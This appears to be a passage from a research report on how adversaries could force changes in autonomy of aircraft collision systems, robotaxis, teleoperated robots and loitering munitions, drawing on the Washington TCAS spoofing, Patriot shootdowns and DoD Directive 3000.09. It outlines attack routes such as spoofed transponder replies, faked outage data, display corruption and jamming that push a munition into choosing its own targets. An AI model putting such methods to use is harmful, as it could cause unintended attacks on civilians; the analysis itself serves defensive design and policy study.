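The data make an equipment fault very unlikely. Aircraft from two manufacturers behaved the same way, and 106 of the 110 recorded messages gave exactly the same altitude for the intruder. The reported distances did not fit any single stationary object, so either an unseen object flew alongside one airliner after another, or a transmitter on the ground sent replies that made it seem closer than it was. The researchers think the transmitter is more likely. They built one and tested it in a shielded enclosure, where its replies made it appear about 1.9 kilometres closer. Their method used an older type of transponder reply and was simpler than the one from 2024.

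The alerts most likely came from a US government system. Representatives Rick Larsen and Bennie Thompson wrote that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had traced them to a Secret Service counter-drone system, and that the Secret Service had operated it outside the agreed limits (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been testing such technology despite an FAA warning (Fortune, 2025). The Secret Service denied testing any drone systems in the area that day, according to Flying.

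The denial and the FAA's finding could both be true if the system was responding to a suspected drone rather than being tested. Larsen and Thompson asked the government which it was. But Shepardson (2025) reports in *Secret Service, Navy Counter-Drone Technology Testing Led to Faulty Cockpit Alerts* that the FAA attributed the alerts to testing, so the contradiction remains.

In their 2026 paper, Longo and colleagues conclude that a live cyberattack on TCAS has already occurred. They have a strong case that a transmitter made TCAS show pilots aircraft that weren't there, which is enough to show that this can happen outside a laboratory. But calling it an attack goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that whoever ran the transmitter meant to affect airliners. The researchers caution that locating a source doesn't establish who was responsible or why.

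This may also explain how GAO could state in 2026 that nobody had reported a successful cyberattack on aircraft electronics, a statement covered in Biometric Update's *Federal audit finds major gaps in US aviation cybersecurity oversight*. The statement holds if officials classify the Washington alerts as interference from a friendly system. CISA was updating its advisory in response to the new findings, according to Longo and colleagues. The Washington case has no bearing on the false ground command, and there is still no public evidence that anyone has used that command outside a laboratory.

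The motive made no difference to the crews, who had seconds to respond and could not tell a false aircraft from a real one they hadn't spotted yet. Teaching pilots to distrust these instructions would be dangerous, because crews have died after ignoring genuine ones.

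## Can attackers overload the people who decide on the change?

Many changes in autonomy depend on a person who, like the pilots near Washington, has very little time to decide. An operator might have to enable an automatic mode under pressure or take back control at short notice. An attacker who can't trigger the change through the machine itself may still be able to overload that person.

Attackers can interfere with operators in three main ways. They can flood operators with real or false threats or requests. They can corrupt the display, so that a capable operator bases decisions on false information. Or they can delay and degrade the video and commands that pass between operator and machine until nobody could control the machine well.

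Much of the best evidence comes from cases without an attacker, such as the Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, studies of how long drivers take to resume control, and the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco in December 2025. These analogies show how people cope with conditions that an attacker might try to create, but not whether an attacker could create them.

### Too many questions at once

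On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers at a time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and driverless taxis from Alphabet's Waymo stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the San Francisco outage. But a car sometimes requests confirmation first from remote "fleet response" staff, whose role is described in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). During the outage, many cars sent requests at about the same time, which created a backlog, and the late answers added to the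 congestion.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose 20 staff each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. Normal demand of 20 requests a minute leaves them plenty of time. At 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. If demand then returns to normal, clearing the queue takes another half hour. These numbers are invented, but any team large enough for ordinary days will still fall behind when demand exceeds its capacity.

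Real requests can also take longer to handle during a crisis. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote assistance system treats each car separately.

The delays affected emergency services as well as passengers. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, officials at a city hearing heard that at least three Waymo cars had directly hindered emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo apologised and said that the surge in requests had also slowed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. This explanation is plausible, although the company had good reason to blame staffing rather than its cars' driving.

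Anything that makes many vehicles uncertain at once adds to the workload of the same few people. This risk is more relevant than an attack that cuts a city's power, which would be far too large an operation just to delay some taxis.

Waymo's remedy was to have its cars request human input less often. According to Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage*, the company is giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can decide more independently. This makes sense when an outage is accidental, but it also means that outage information can trigger a change in autonomy. An attacker who could fake that information might get the cars to stop requesting human input.

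Adaptive automation like the system De Greef and Arciszewski designed for warships would make this shift immediately, by handing work to the machine once the crew has too much. US policy on autonomous weapons also makes an exception for defence against saturation attacks, in which an enemy sends more threats than people can handle.

### One minute to identify a Tornado

A Patriot battery detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it.

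On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both people on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and received no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

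The Tornado would probably have survived if the crew had waited, because the computer would have reclassified it when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training also focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the weapons Iraq had.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters through a radio relay at another battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for one of the two identification systems in use, and the Tornado's crew didn't know that their equipment for the other was faulty.

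The American account gives that fault more weight. In DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command said the failure of the aircraft's identification equipment led the Patriot system to misidentify it, and that the crew had followed their procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes, along with the computer's very broad definition of an anti-radiation missile. The British explanation is better because it explains why one equipment failure was enough to get an aircraft shot down.

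### The order that fired a missile

After the Tornado incident, commanders wanted another check before each launch. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented the launchers from firing. The system could then stay in automatic mode but could not attack anything until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

The Patriot system then reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference involving radar. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning to prepare for an attack. But the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor looked for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

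A false track and one ambiguous switch turned the director's preparation into an attack. In this report's terms, the standby setting had removed the permission to attack, and he restored it without realising. He either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not personally hold the operators responsible, according to a 2004 news story in the AI Incident Database.

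In 1992, Hawley had warned the Army about its use of automation, so he has an interest in reading the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, supports him on the main point. It found that the operating protocol was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles that Patriot had to engage, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

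With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate system produces a lot of false warnings. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that two of 11 actual Patriot engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft.

The crews had reason to be wary. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a battery, describes false targets that the system labelled as incoming ballistic missiles. Some did not exist and others were American aircraft. The problem also predated that war. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon review of the 1991 Gulf War, counted at least 60 false missile alarms, in addition to the false targets that Patriots detected.

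In each of the 2003 shootdowns, a single convincing track, not a flood of targets, reached people who had little time and had learned to trust the machine. An attacker who could create such a track might get the same result. But nobody has shown that an enemy caused either shootdown, and the cases are little help in estimating how many targets it takes to overload a crew.

They also show how an error can reduce autonomy afterwards. The Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to engage, even in self-defence. Warnings of a ballistic missile often leave too little time to ask for permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept. An enemy who provoked one mistaken shootdown could perhaps disable a whole air defence system in the same way, by making the defenders stop trusting it.

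The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which works only if they are prepared for it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of aircraft. About a decade later, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is set to.

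### How long does it take to resume control?

Taking control back also takes time, and researchers have measured this delay most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. The best-known synthesis is Zhang and others' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used its data on 519 average takeover times and 18 factors that might influence them, including the driver's age, what else the driver is doing, whether the alert is a sound, a light or a vibration, and how urgent the situation is.

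Drivers' reported mean takeover times average 2.72 seconds and range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025). At 30 metres a second, roughly motorway speed, a car travels about 82 metres in 2.72 seconds. Because these are group averages, a designer who allowed only 2.72 seconds would leave many drivers too little time.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, with a long tail of slow responses. Eriksson and Stanton therefore argued that researchers should publish the full distribution. Their drivers were not in danger and could take their time, so 25.7 seconds is not a measure of how long a driver needs in an emergency.

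Speed is also a poor measure of whether a takeover is safe. A driver can grab the wheel within a second and still not know what is happening on the road. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* notes that mental load and understanding of the situation affect how well people drive after taking over. Much of the research uses simulators, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially.

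These studies are again an analogy for attacks on weapons or robots. No attacker chose when the request came, and the driver sits in the vehicle and can see the road through the windscreen, which a remote operator can't. Still, an attacker would want to force a takeover when the operator is busy and the situation is urgent, so the average is the wrong number to use when planning for an attack.

### False pictures and slow links

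More direct evidence comes from research on attacks against people who control robots remotely. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reviews about 130 publications relevant to four-legged robots of the kind that inspect factories and help with bomb disposal. Only 15 include tests on such robots. Most of the rest concern cars, drones and industrial machines, so much of the evidence for four-legged robots also relies on analogy.

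An attacker who corrupts the display doesn't have to touch the robot's controls, because the misled operator still sends it genuine commands. The attacker could replace live video with an old recording, so the operator watches a harmless scene while something else happens. They could also overlay a false battery warning on the video, which might make the operator hurry or turn back.

In the strongest experiment in this group, Kwon and Ueda altered the data passing between a remote machine and its operator. They worked out when an attacker could change the machine's movements while the operator's readings still looked normal, and used a robot arm to confirm that this was feasible over a link between the United States and Japan. The experiment shows that operators can lose control without any sign of it, but Kwon and Ueda didn't test whether this would lead operators to switch modes.

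Delay impairs an operator's performance even when the information on the screen is accurate. Sabouri reports that performance suffers substantially when the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds, and that precise handling becomes impossible beyond 500. An uneven delay can also give operators who wear virtual-reality headsets *cybersickness*, a form of motion sickness with nausea and disorientation, even if the average delay is acceptable. The symptoms can last one to five hours, so a short attack at the start of a mission might impair the operator for the rest of it. However, many of the experiments on attacks against operators had fewer than 50 trials, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of how often an attack would work.

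Software can try to detect cybersickness, for instance from head movements. One detector reached an F1 score of 91.1%, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Its test subjects were seated virtual reality users who weren't controlling a robot. In another study, Kundu and colleagues designed inputs to fool such detectors and cut the accuracy of two types by factors of about 4.7 and 5.9.

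### Four demands on a handover

If an operator is impaired, the obvious response is to let the robot take over. Sabouri lists four requirements for this transfer. It should be gradual, in proportion to the impairment, and stable, so that the handover doesn't make the robot fall. It should resist attack, because an adversary might trigger the transfer to remove the human and then exploit the less capable machine. It should also be reversible once the operator has recovered.

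A strict requirement that attackers must never be able to trigger the transfer of control contradicts the transfer's purpose. If the robot always takes over when its operator is impaired, an attacker who can make the operator ill can trigger the transfer. A better detector doesn't help, because the operator really is impaired. The only way to prevent this transfer is to leave a sick operator in control.

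The transfer could be limited so that an attacker who causes it gains little. The robot could take over balance and come to a safe stop, without permission to continue the mission or use its arm. The attacker could still make the robot stand still, which may be acceptable during a factory inspection but could be what the attacker wanted during a rescue.

It is hard to transfer control gradually while keeping a robot stable. If the operator steers left around a pillar and the software steers right, averaging their commands sends the robot into the pillar. Sabouri's proposed steps avoid some of this problem by limiting speed first, then helping with obstacles and gait, and only later giving the robot full control. But a robot that loses its footing on stairs can't wait for a gradual handover. In one study, software predicted falls with 95% accuracy 395 milliseconds ahead, which is far less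 time than a driver needs to take over a car. An emergency stop doesn't solve the problem either, because a four-legged robot that stops mid-step may fall.

The two demands are compatible if they apply to different functions. The machine can take over balance at once and navigation in steps, while a person still makes the decisions about the mission.

Gradual transfer also limits the harm from false alarms, which could be common. Suppose an operator is impaired 2% of the time, and a detector catches 91% of impaired minutes but wrongly flags 9% of healthy ones. In 1,000 minutes, it would raise about 18 correct alarms and 88 false ones. If every alarm removed the operator completely, about five out of six removals would be mistakes. A small reduction in speed would do much less damage. But gradual transfer could also let an attacker shift control a little at a time without the operator noticing.

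Reversibility and resistance to attack are the hardest pair to reconcile, because someone or something has to decide when the operator has recovered. If the detector decides, an attacker who fools it can keep a healthy operator out. Leaving the decision to the operator lets an intruder at the operator's station take control, or an operator who is still ill. People sometimes misjudge their own condition, as the naval officers did when they underrated their workload.

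A second operator with a separate display and link could decide instead. This is probably the best solution, but it takes operator time, which ran short in San Francisco. If one backup operator covers ten robots, an attacker who disrupts three crews at once may leave two robots waiting. The backup operator also needs time to understand an unfamiliar situation.

Sabouri suggests that a robot should treat signs of operator impairment as a suspected coordinated attack if the link is also behaving strangely. Doing so would help investigators and might justify calling the second operator sooner. It doesn't settle who should be in control, because the operator is ill whether or not an attack is the cause. Poor links also cause cybersickness, so the two signs will sometimes appear together without any attacker.

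The four demands can therefore be met together only if the robot can reach a safe position by itself, the mission can wait, and a second person is free to take over. If any of these conditions is missing, the designer has to choose, for example between a robot that an attacker can stop and one that a sick operator can keep driving. Even under these conditions, meeting all four demands is only a proposal so far. Sabouri rates protections for operators with headsets as laboratory technology and lists the recovery of a four-legged robot's balance after an attack among the unsolved problems.

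## When could a forced change lead to an unintended attack?

An overloaded operator can leave a taxi blocking a street or a robot standing on a staircase. If the machine is armed, the same loss of control can kill people whom nobody meant to attack. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls this an *unintended engagement*. The term covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, and collateral damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow.

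Most forced changes prevent attacks. According to CSIS, most drones that lose their operator's link crash or drift off course. A forced change can lead to an unintended attack when the weapon can still attack but the person who might have caught a mistake can no longer step in.

### One munition, step by step

A *loitering munition* flies to an area, waits there, and dives on a target when one appears. Suppose an operator sends one to search a five-by-five-kilometre area 40 kilometres away for rocket launchers. It flies and searches by itself and shows the operator possible targets, but it may attack only a target the operator approves.

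During *navigation*, jamming might make the munition drift or crash. A false position doesn't change the munition's permissions, but it moves the area where they apply. If the calculated position is off by three kilometres along one side of the square, only 40% of the ground the munition searches is inside the square the operator chose. This doesn't cause an attack by itself, because the operator still has to approve a target and may notice that the video doesn't match the map.

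Cutting the link during the *search* mostly just delays the munition. But its battery keeps draining, and the designer has to decide what the munition does when the battery is nearly empty. If it lands or destroys itself over empty ground, it harms few people. A designer who wanted to avoid wasting an expensive weapon might instead let it attack the best candidate it had found. A jammer could then cause that attack just by blocking the link until the battery ran low.

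A forced transition matters most during *target choice*. If the lost-link rule lets the munition choose its own target, jamming removes the operator from the decision about whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher or a lorry. An earlier false position also causes harm at this stage, because the munition may be choosing among vehicles in the wrong village.

Once the munition is *tracking* an approved target, losing the link has much the same effect as it does on a drone with target lock. The main danger is that the tracker moves to another object. The munition would then be following something else, although its permission state would still formally cover one approved target.

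In the final *attack*, a broken link takes away only the operator's last chance to correct or abort.

### Four different outcomes

The differences between these cases matter a lot for deciding what went wrong. People on the ground may see little difference, because in each case a munition arrives after its link has failed.

In the first case, the munition finishes an attack on a target that a person chose, as with target lock. The attack is unintended only if the person chose the wrong target or the situation has since changed.

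In the second case, the munition chooses a new target after losing the link. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its search area contains ten rocket launchers and 200 civilian lorries, and its software recognises 90% of the launchers but mistakes 2% of the lorries for launchers. It will find nine real targets and four false ones. An operator who approves every real target and rejects nine out of ten false ones reduces the share of wrong targets to about 4%. Without the operator, the share is 31%. If a false position has also led the munition to search a town with 200 lorries and no launchers, every target it finds is wrong. The software is equally accurate in all three situations, so testing its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

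Directive 3000.09 also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A munition can then switch from one tank in that formation to another without choosing a new target in the directive's sense. A type of target doesn't count as a specific group, so a munition that attacks any tank of a certain model has chosen a new target.

In the third case, the target was right when the operator chose it, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. The harm depends mainly on how long ago the operator chose the target. Suppose civilians arrive and stay near the target once every 20 minutes on average. The probability that this happens within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/20). It is about 1% for the last 15 seconds of a dive and 39% for a ten-minute flight.

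The fourth case is a failure to defend, in which an adversary forces a defensive weapon into a safe mode and an incoming missile gets through. This isn't an unintended engagement under the directive, because the defender used no force. It can still kill more people than a stray munition would, so stopping whenever something looks wrong isn't a safe rule for every weapon. The directive's glossary takes account of this by defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and explicitly not as never attacking anything.

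### The rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of the directive, addressed the second case with a rule for *semi-autonomous* weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an unmanned platform, its designers had to make sure that it would not select and attack new targets when communications degraded or failed. Three senior officials could approve a weapon that fell outside the rule, once before formal development and again before fielding.

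The 2023 edition no longer contains this sentence. A weapon that chooses its own targets in any of its intended modes now counts as autonomous, and it generally needs senior approval at the same two stages. A munition designed to start choosing targets when it loses its link would fall under this requirement, even if an operator controlled it most of the time.

Accounts differed somewhat on how much the new edition changed. Breaking Defense quoted a description of it at its release as "not a major policy change", along with the point that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. The first description is closer to the text on lost links, because senior officials could approve such a munition under either edition. But engineers lost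 a useful tool in the old sentence, which was a plain requirement they could test by cutting the link and watching what the weapon did.

The new requirement also depends on what the weapon's developers intend. If an intruder edits a munition's lost-link setting so that it starts choosing targets, the munition is still classified as semi-autonomous. The directive's rules on cybersecurity and tampering cover that possibility, but they require appropriate protection and don't prescribe what the weapon should do.

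False positions expose a different gap in both editions. Each counts some missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. A false position can defeat those procedures by bringing the missile to the wrong place, where the seeker switches on as planned and finds something else. This can happen with a weapon that needed no senior review, and without anyone changing its permissions.

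### Stopping, interference and saturation attacks

Several other rules changed between the two editions.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| An attack that can't stay within its limits | Time limit; end the attack or *seek* operator input | Limits on time, area and other conditions; end the attack or *obtain* operator input |
| Outside parties | Guard against their taking control | Guard against their interfering |
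| Defence against saturation attacks | Supervised weapons on or at crewed sites and platforms; no human targets | Supervised weapons against equipment only; may work over a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No separate exception | Supervised weapons against equipment, without senior review |
| Urgent waivers | Could not remove the legal review | No such limit, though a separate duty to review remains |

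The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters under jamming. A munition that requests instructions and receives no reply has sought input but not obtained it, so the 2023 wording would require it to end the attack. However, this rule applies only when the weapon can't complete the attack within its limits, and losing the link doesn't by itself violate those limits. The new limit on area is an improvement, but a munition with a false position could cross the boundary without detecting it.

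"Interfering" is also broader than taking control. Someone who jams a link interferes with the weapon without controlling it, and the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. An approved weapon needs a new review if the expected enemy countermeasures change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. This rule is sensible because a new kind of jammer can appear within months, but it depends on somebody noticing and reporting the change, and units in combat have more urgent tasks.

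Both editions exempt supervised defences against saturation attacks from the senior review, because a crew that had to approve every shot would be too slow. But the attacker controls the number of incoming threats, and could send cheap drones to make a crew switch its defences to automatic while friendly or civilian aircraft were nearby. The exemption covers only defences that target equipment, but this offers those aircraft little protection because an aircraft with a pilot inside still counts as equipment.

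Allowing defence over a network has a similar drawback. A weapon on a ship's deck can be connected to its operator by cable, but one farther away may need a radio link for supervision. If an enemy jams that link, the defenders must either let the weapon continue unsupervised or lose its protection during the kind of attack it was built to stop. The directive requires that operators of supervised weapons be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even when the weapon fails. This suggests shutting the weapon down if the link is lost, although the people on the ship might reasonably disagree.

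### Is there a later edition?

In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires a review of the directive every year and set a 90-day deadline for a first update, which passed on 3 September. As of early December, there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued an update.

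Despite that silence, the 2023 text may no longer apply. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The revised doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true if the official was referring only to current systems.

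The memorandum sets two aims for the update that conflict under jamming. The first is that no adversary should be able to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, which favours weapons that keep operating without a link. The second is *controllability*, which requires that people be able to monitor a system and correct it, and they can't do that with a munition that has no link. The Pentagon is also preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and robots to begin operating by October 2027.

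CSIS argues that the update should cover more than munitions, and that software that combines sensor data and assigns targets to many drones should itself count as an autonomous weapon if it can select and attack targets without an operator. The argument applies well to forced transitions, because false data in such software could redirect a whole group of munitions even if their own links and sensors were working properly.

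### Who is responsible?

Suppose an enemy jammer cuts the munition's link, and the munition then chooses a target by itself and hits a bus. The commander could blame the jamming, the enemy could blame the commander, and both could blame the designer.

US policy places the legal duty on the people who authorise, direct or operate such a weapon. They must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, a requirement that the 2023 edition kept, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Appropriate care depends partly on what the commander could foresee, and a lost link is foreseeable in a war where both sides jam constantly. A commander who launches a munition knowing that it will choose its own targets when jammed therefore has a weak excuse if it does so.

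Responsibility shifts if the enemy did more than jam the munition. Jamming an incoming munition is usually self-defense, and the side that launched it keeps most of the responsibility for where it lands. But an enemy who feeds it a false position to send it into a hospital has in effect carried out their own attack. The case is harder when a defender uses a false position to divert a munition from a base and it lands on houses. The defender probably had a duty to consider who lived there, but may have had only seconds to do so.

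It is also easy to blame the last person involved too heavily, as the Army board arguably did after the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18. This would be even less fair after a forced transition, because the enemy has removed the operator's ability to act.

Legal review is supposed to catch such problems before anyone uses the weapon. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States isn't a member but requires reviews under its own policy, including when it modifies a weapon. A review that considers only normal operation could approve the munition above, because it attacks only with an operator's approval while the link works. To catch the problem, reviewers would have to assess how the munition behaves without a link, almost as if it were a separate weapon.

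Reviewers are under pressure to finish sooner. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 asks for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth later issued a corrected copy. Ten days may be plenty for a net launcher, but it is enough for a networked interceptor with several modes only if the information already includes tests of what the interceptor does under jamming.

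### What states want, and the UN talks

Governments mostly agree that people must remain responsible, but they disagree about how much control this requires. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment". An article on command responsibility in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several other positions. Britain's rules call for "appropriate human oversight", though a related British document also refers to meaningful human control. NATO's principles require clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement at the UN talks. Australia did not join them, and The Cove describes Australia's position as permissive.

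The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed stricter rules since 2021. They would ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. They would limit the targets, area, duration and situations of use for other autonomous weapons, and require that humans be able to supervise them and intervene in time.

Jamming gives the dispute over the wording of "meaningful human control" practical consequences. An adversary can take away control during the flight but can't undo decisions the operator made before launch, such as the search area, the time limit and the type of target. If those decisions are enough for human control, the munition can lawfully continue without a link. If a person must be able to intervene until the end, it has to stop when the link is lost. The Red Cross position points to the second interpretation, while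 the US directive allows the first with senior approval. The term could mean either, which may be one reason so many states can support it.

Congress has been considering a more detailed standard. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" and that human operators be able to supervise them. It matters a great deal whether operators must be able to do so during jamming or only under normal conditions.

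The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An expert group had a mandate to work out the elements of an agreement and was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text, and the states haven't agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Whatever the conference decided, no treaty on these weapons was in force at the end of 2026, because 20 states must first accept a new protocol to the convention. For now, the general law of war and the policy of the country that launched a munition govern what it may do after it loses its link.

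### Escalation and false blame

An unintended attack is more dangerous if it hits a country that was not yet in the war, or provokes one that was holding back. An adversary might want either outcome. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the White House memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that enemies could manipulate hastily fielded American weapons into harming friendly troops or civilians (Gallego, 2026). The host country might then restrict American bases or overflights. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this risk but named no case in which it had happened.

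The plan he describes is plausible because the attacker wouldn't have to control the weapon reliably if a single hit on an allied village would have the desired political effect. But it would be difficult to carry out, because the attacker would need a weapon that can still attack after the interference, a suitable victim within its reach, and some confidence that investigators wouldn't find the cause. Jamming at random near a base is much more likely to crash a drone than to cause such an attack.

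Finding the cause of an unintended attack would be hard. A loitering munition usually destroys its own records when it explodes, and the jamming that forced the change may have stopped it from sending them first. The directive calls for technology that the relevant personnel can audit, but they can audit it only if the data survive. Radio recordings from nearby can show that somebody was transmitting but not what they intended, as with the false alerts over Washington.

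The victim also has good reason to doubt an honest explanation. A government that had ordered the attack would also claim interference, so the claim is weak evidence. Letting the victim inspect the weapon's software and logs would be more convincing, but it would also show a possible enemy how to manipulate the next munition. A month-long investigation would also be too late if the victim has to decide on a response within two days.

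The rules a weapon follows when it is jammed can also cause escalation before anyone has attacked. Jamming is routine near many front lines and sometimes affects neutral countries, as the interference with civil aviation in the Baltic shows. If a munition gains permission to attack when its link fails, routine jamming could trigger an attack, and the people running the jammer may not know this. Weapons that shut down under jamming carry a different risk, because commanders who expect to lose their defences as soon as jamming starts have a reason to shoot early or grant broad permissions in advance.

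### Has it happened?

No public case appears to show an adversary forcing a weapon to attack a target its operators did not intend. The closest case is the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18, which began when interference produced a false track, but nobody has shown that an enemy caused the interference.

Russia's V2U loitering munition is a more recent reason for concern. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that it reportedly selects and attacks targets without radio control. The evidence on how autonomous it is remains unsettled. CSIS calls the V2U fully autonomous but also writes that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish. If Tan's description is right, jamming the V2U's link wouldn't force a change, because the munition would already be choosing its own targets. A false position or a decoy could still lead it to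 the wrong targets, and no operator could call it back.

The lack of public cases is only modest evidence that the risk is low. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, according to CSIS, many of them under heavy jamming. If forced attacks on the wrong target were common, some would probably have become public. But most of those drones can't choose a target without a pilot, so their record is weak evidence about weapons that can. An army that hit the wrong people would also have little reason to publish the details, and might not be able to tell a forced change from an ordinary mistake.

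## How can the switching rules be made hard to exploit?

A designer can protect the signals that trigger a change in autonomy, or write the switching rules so that an attacker gains little by manipulating those signals. Good rules still help after the protection fails, but most proposals for such rules date from 2026, and few people have tried them outside a simulation.

The most specific proposal for weapons comes from a 2026 article by Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, for the Modern War Institute at West Point. It addresses when a weapon should regain a permission it has lost, a question that gets little attention in most fail-safe rules.

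### Fast to remove, slow to restore

Oktenli starts with a loitering munition that responds correctly to jamming. Its link drops, its satellite position becomes unreliable, smoke and decoys interfere with its sensors, and its software withdraws the permission to attack. Then one condition improves, such as when the link briefly returns or a clean position update arrives. If the software simply reverses the rules it used to withdraw permission, that single reading can restore it in full.

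The Bebop 2 drone recovered in much this way when it accepted a false satellite signal and resumed its route. An armed munition with the same rule would regain its permission to attack after receiving a false signal.

Oktenli proposes the rule "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." When a required condition fails, the software immediately removes every permission that depends on it. It restores a permission only after it gets evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new input from the operator, or some combination of these. In his example, one clean camera frame should not cancel out thirty seconds of corrupted data.

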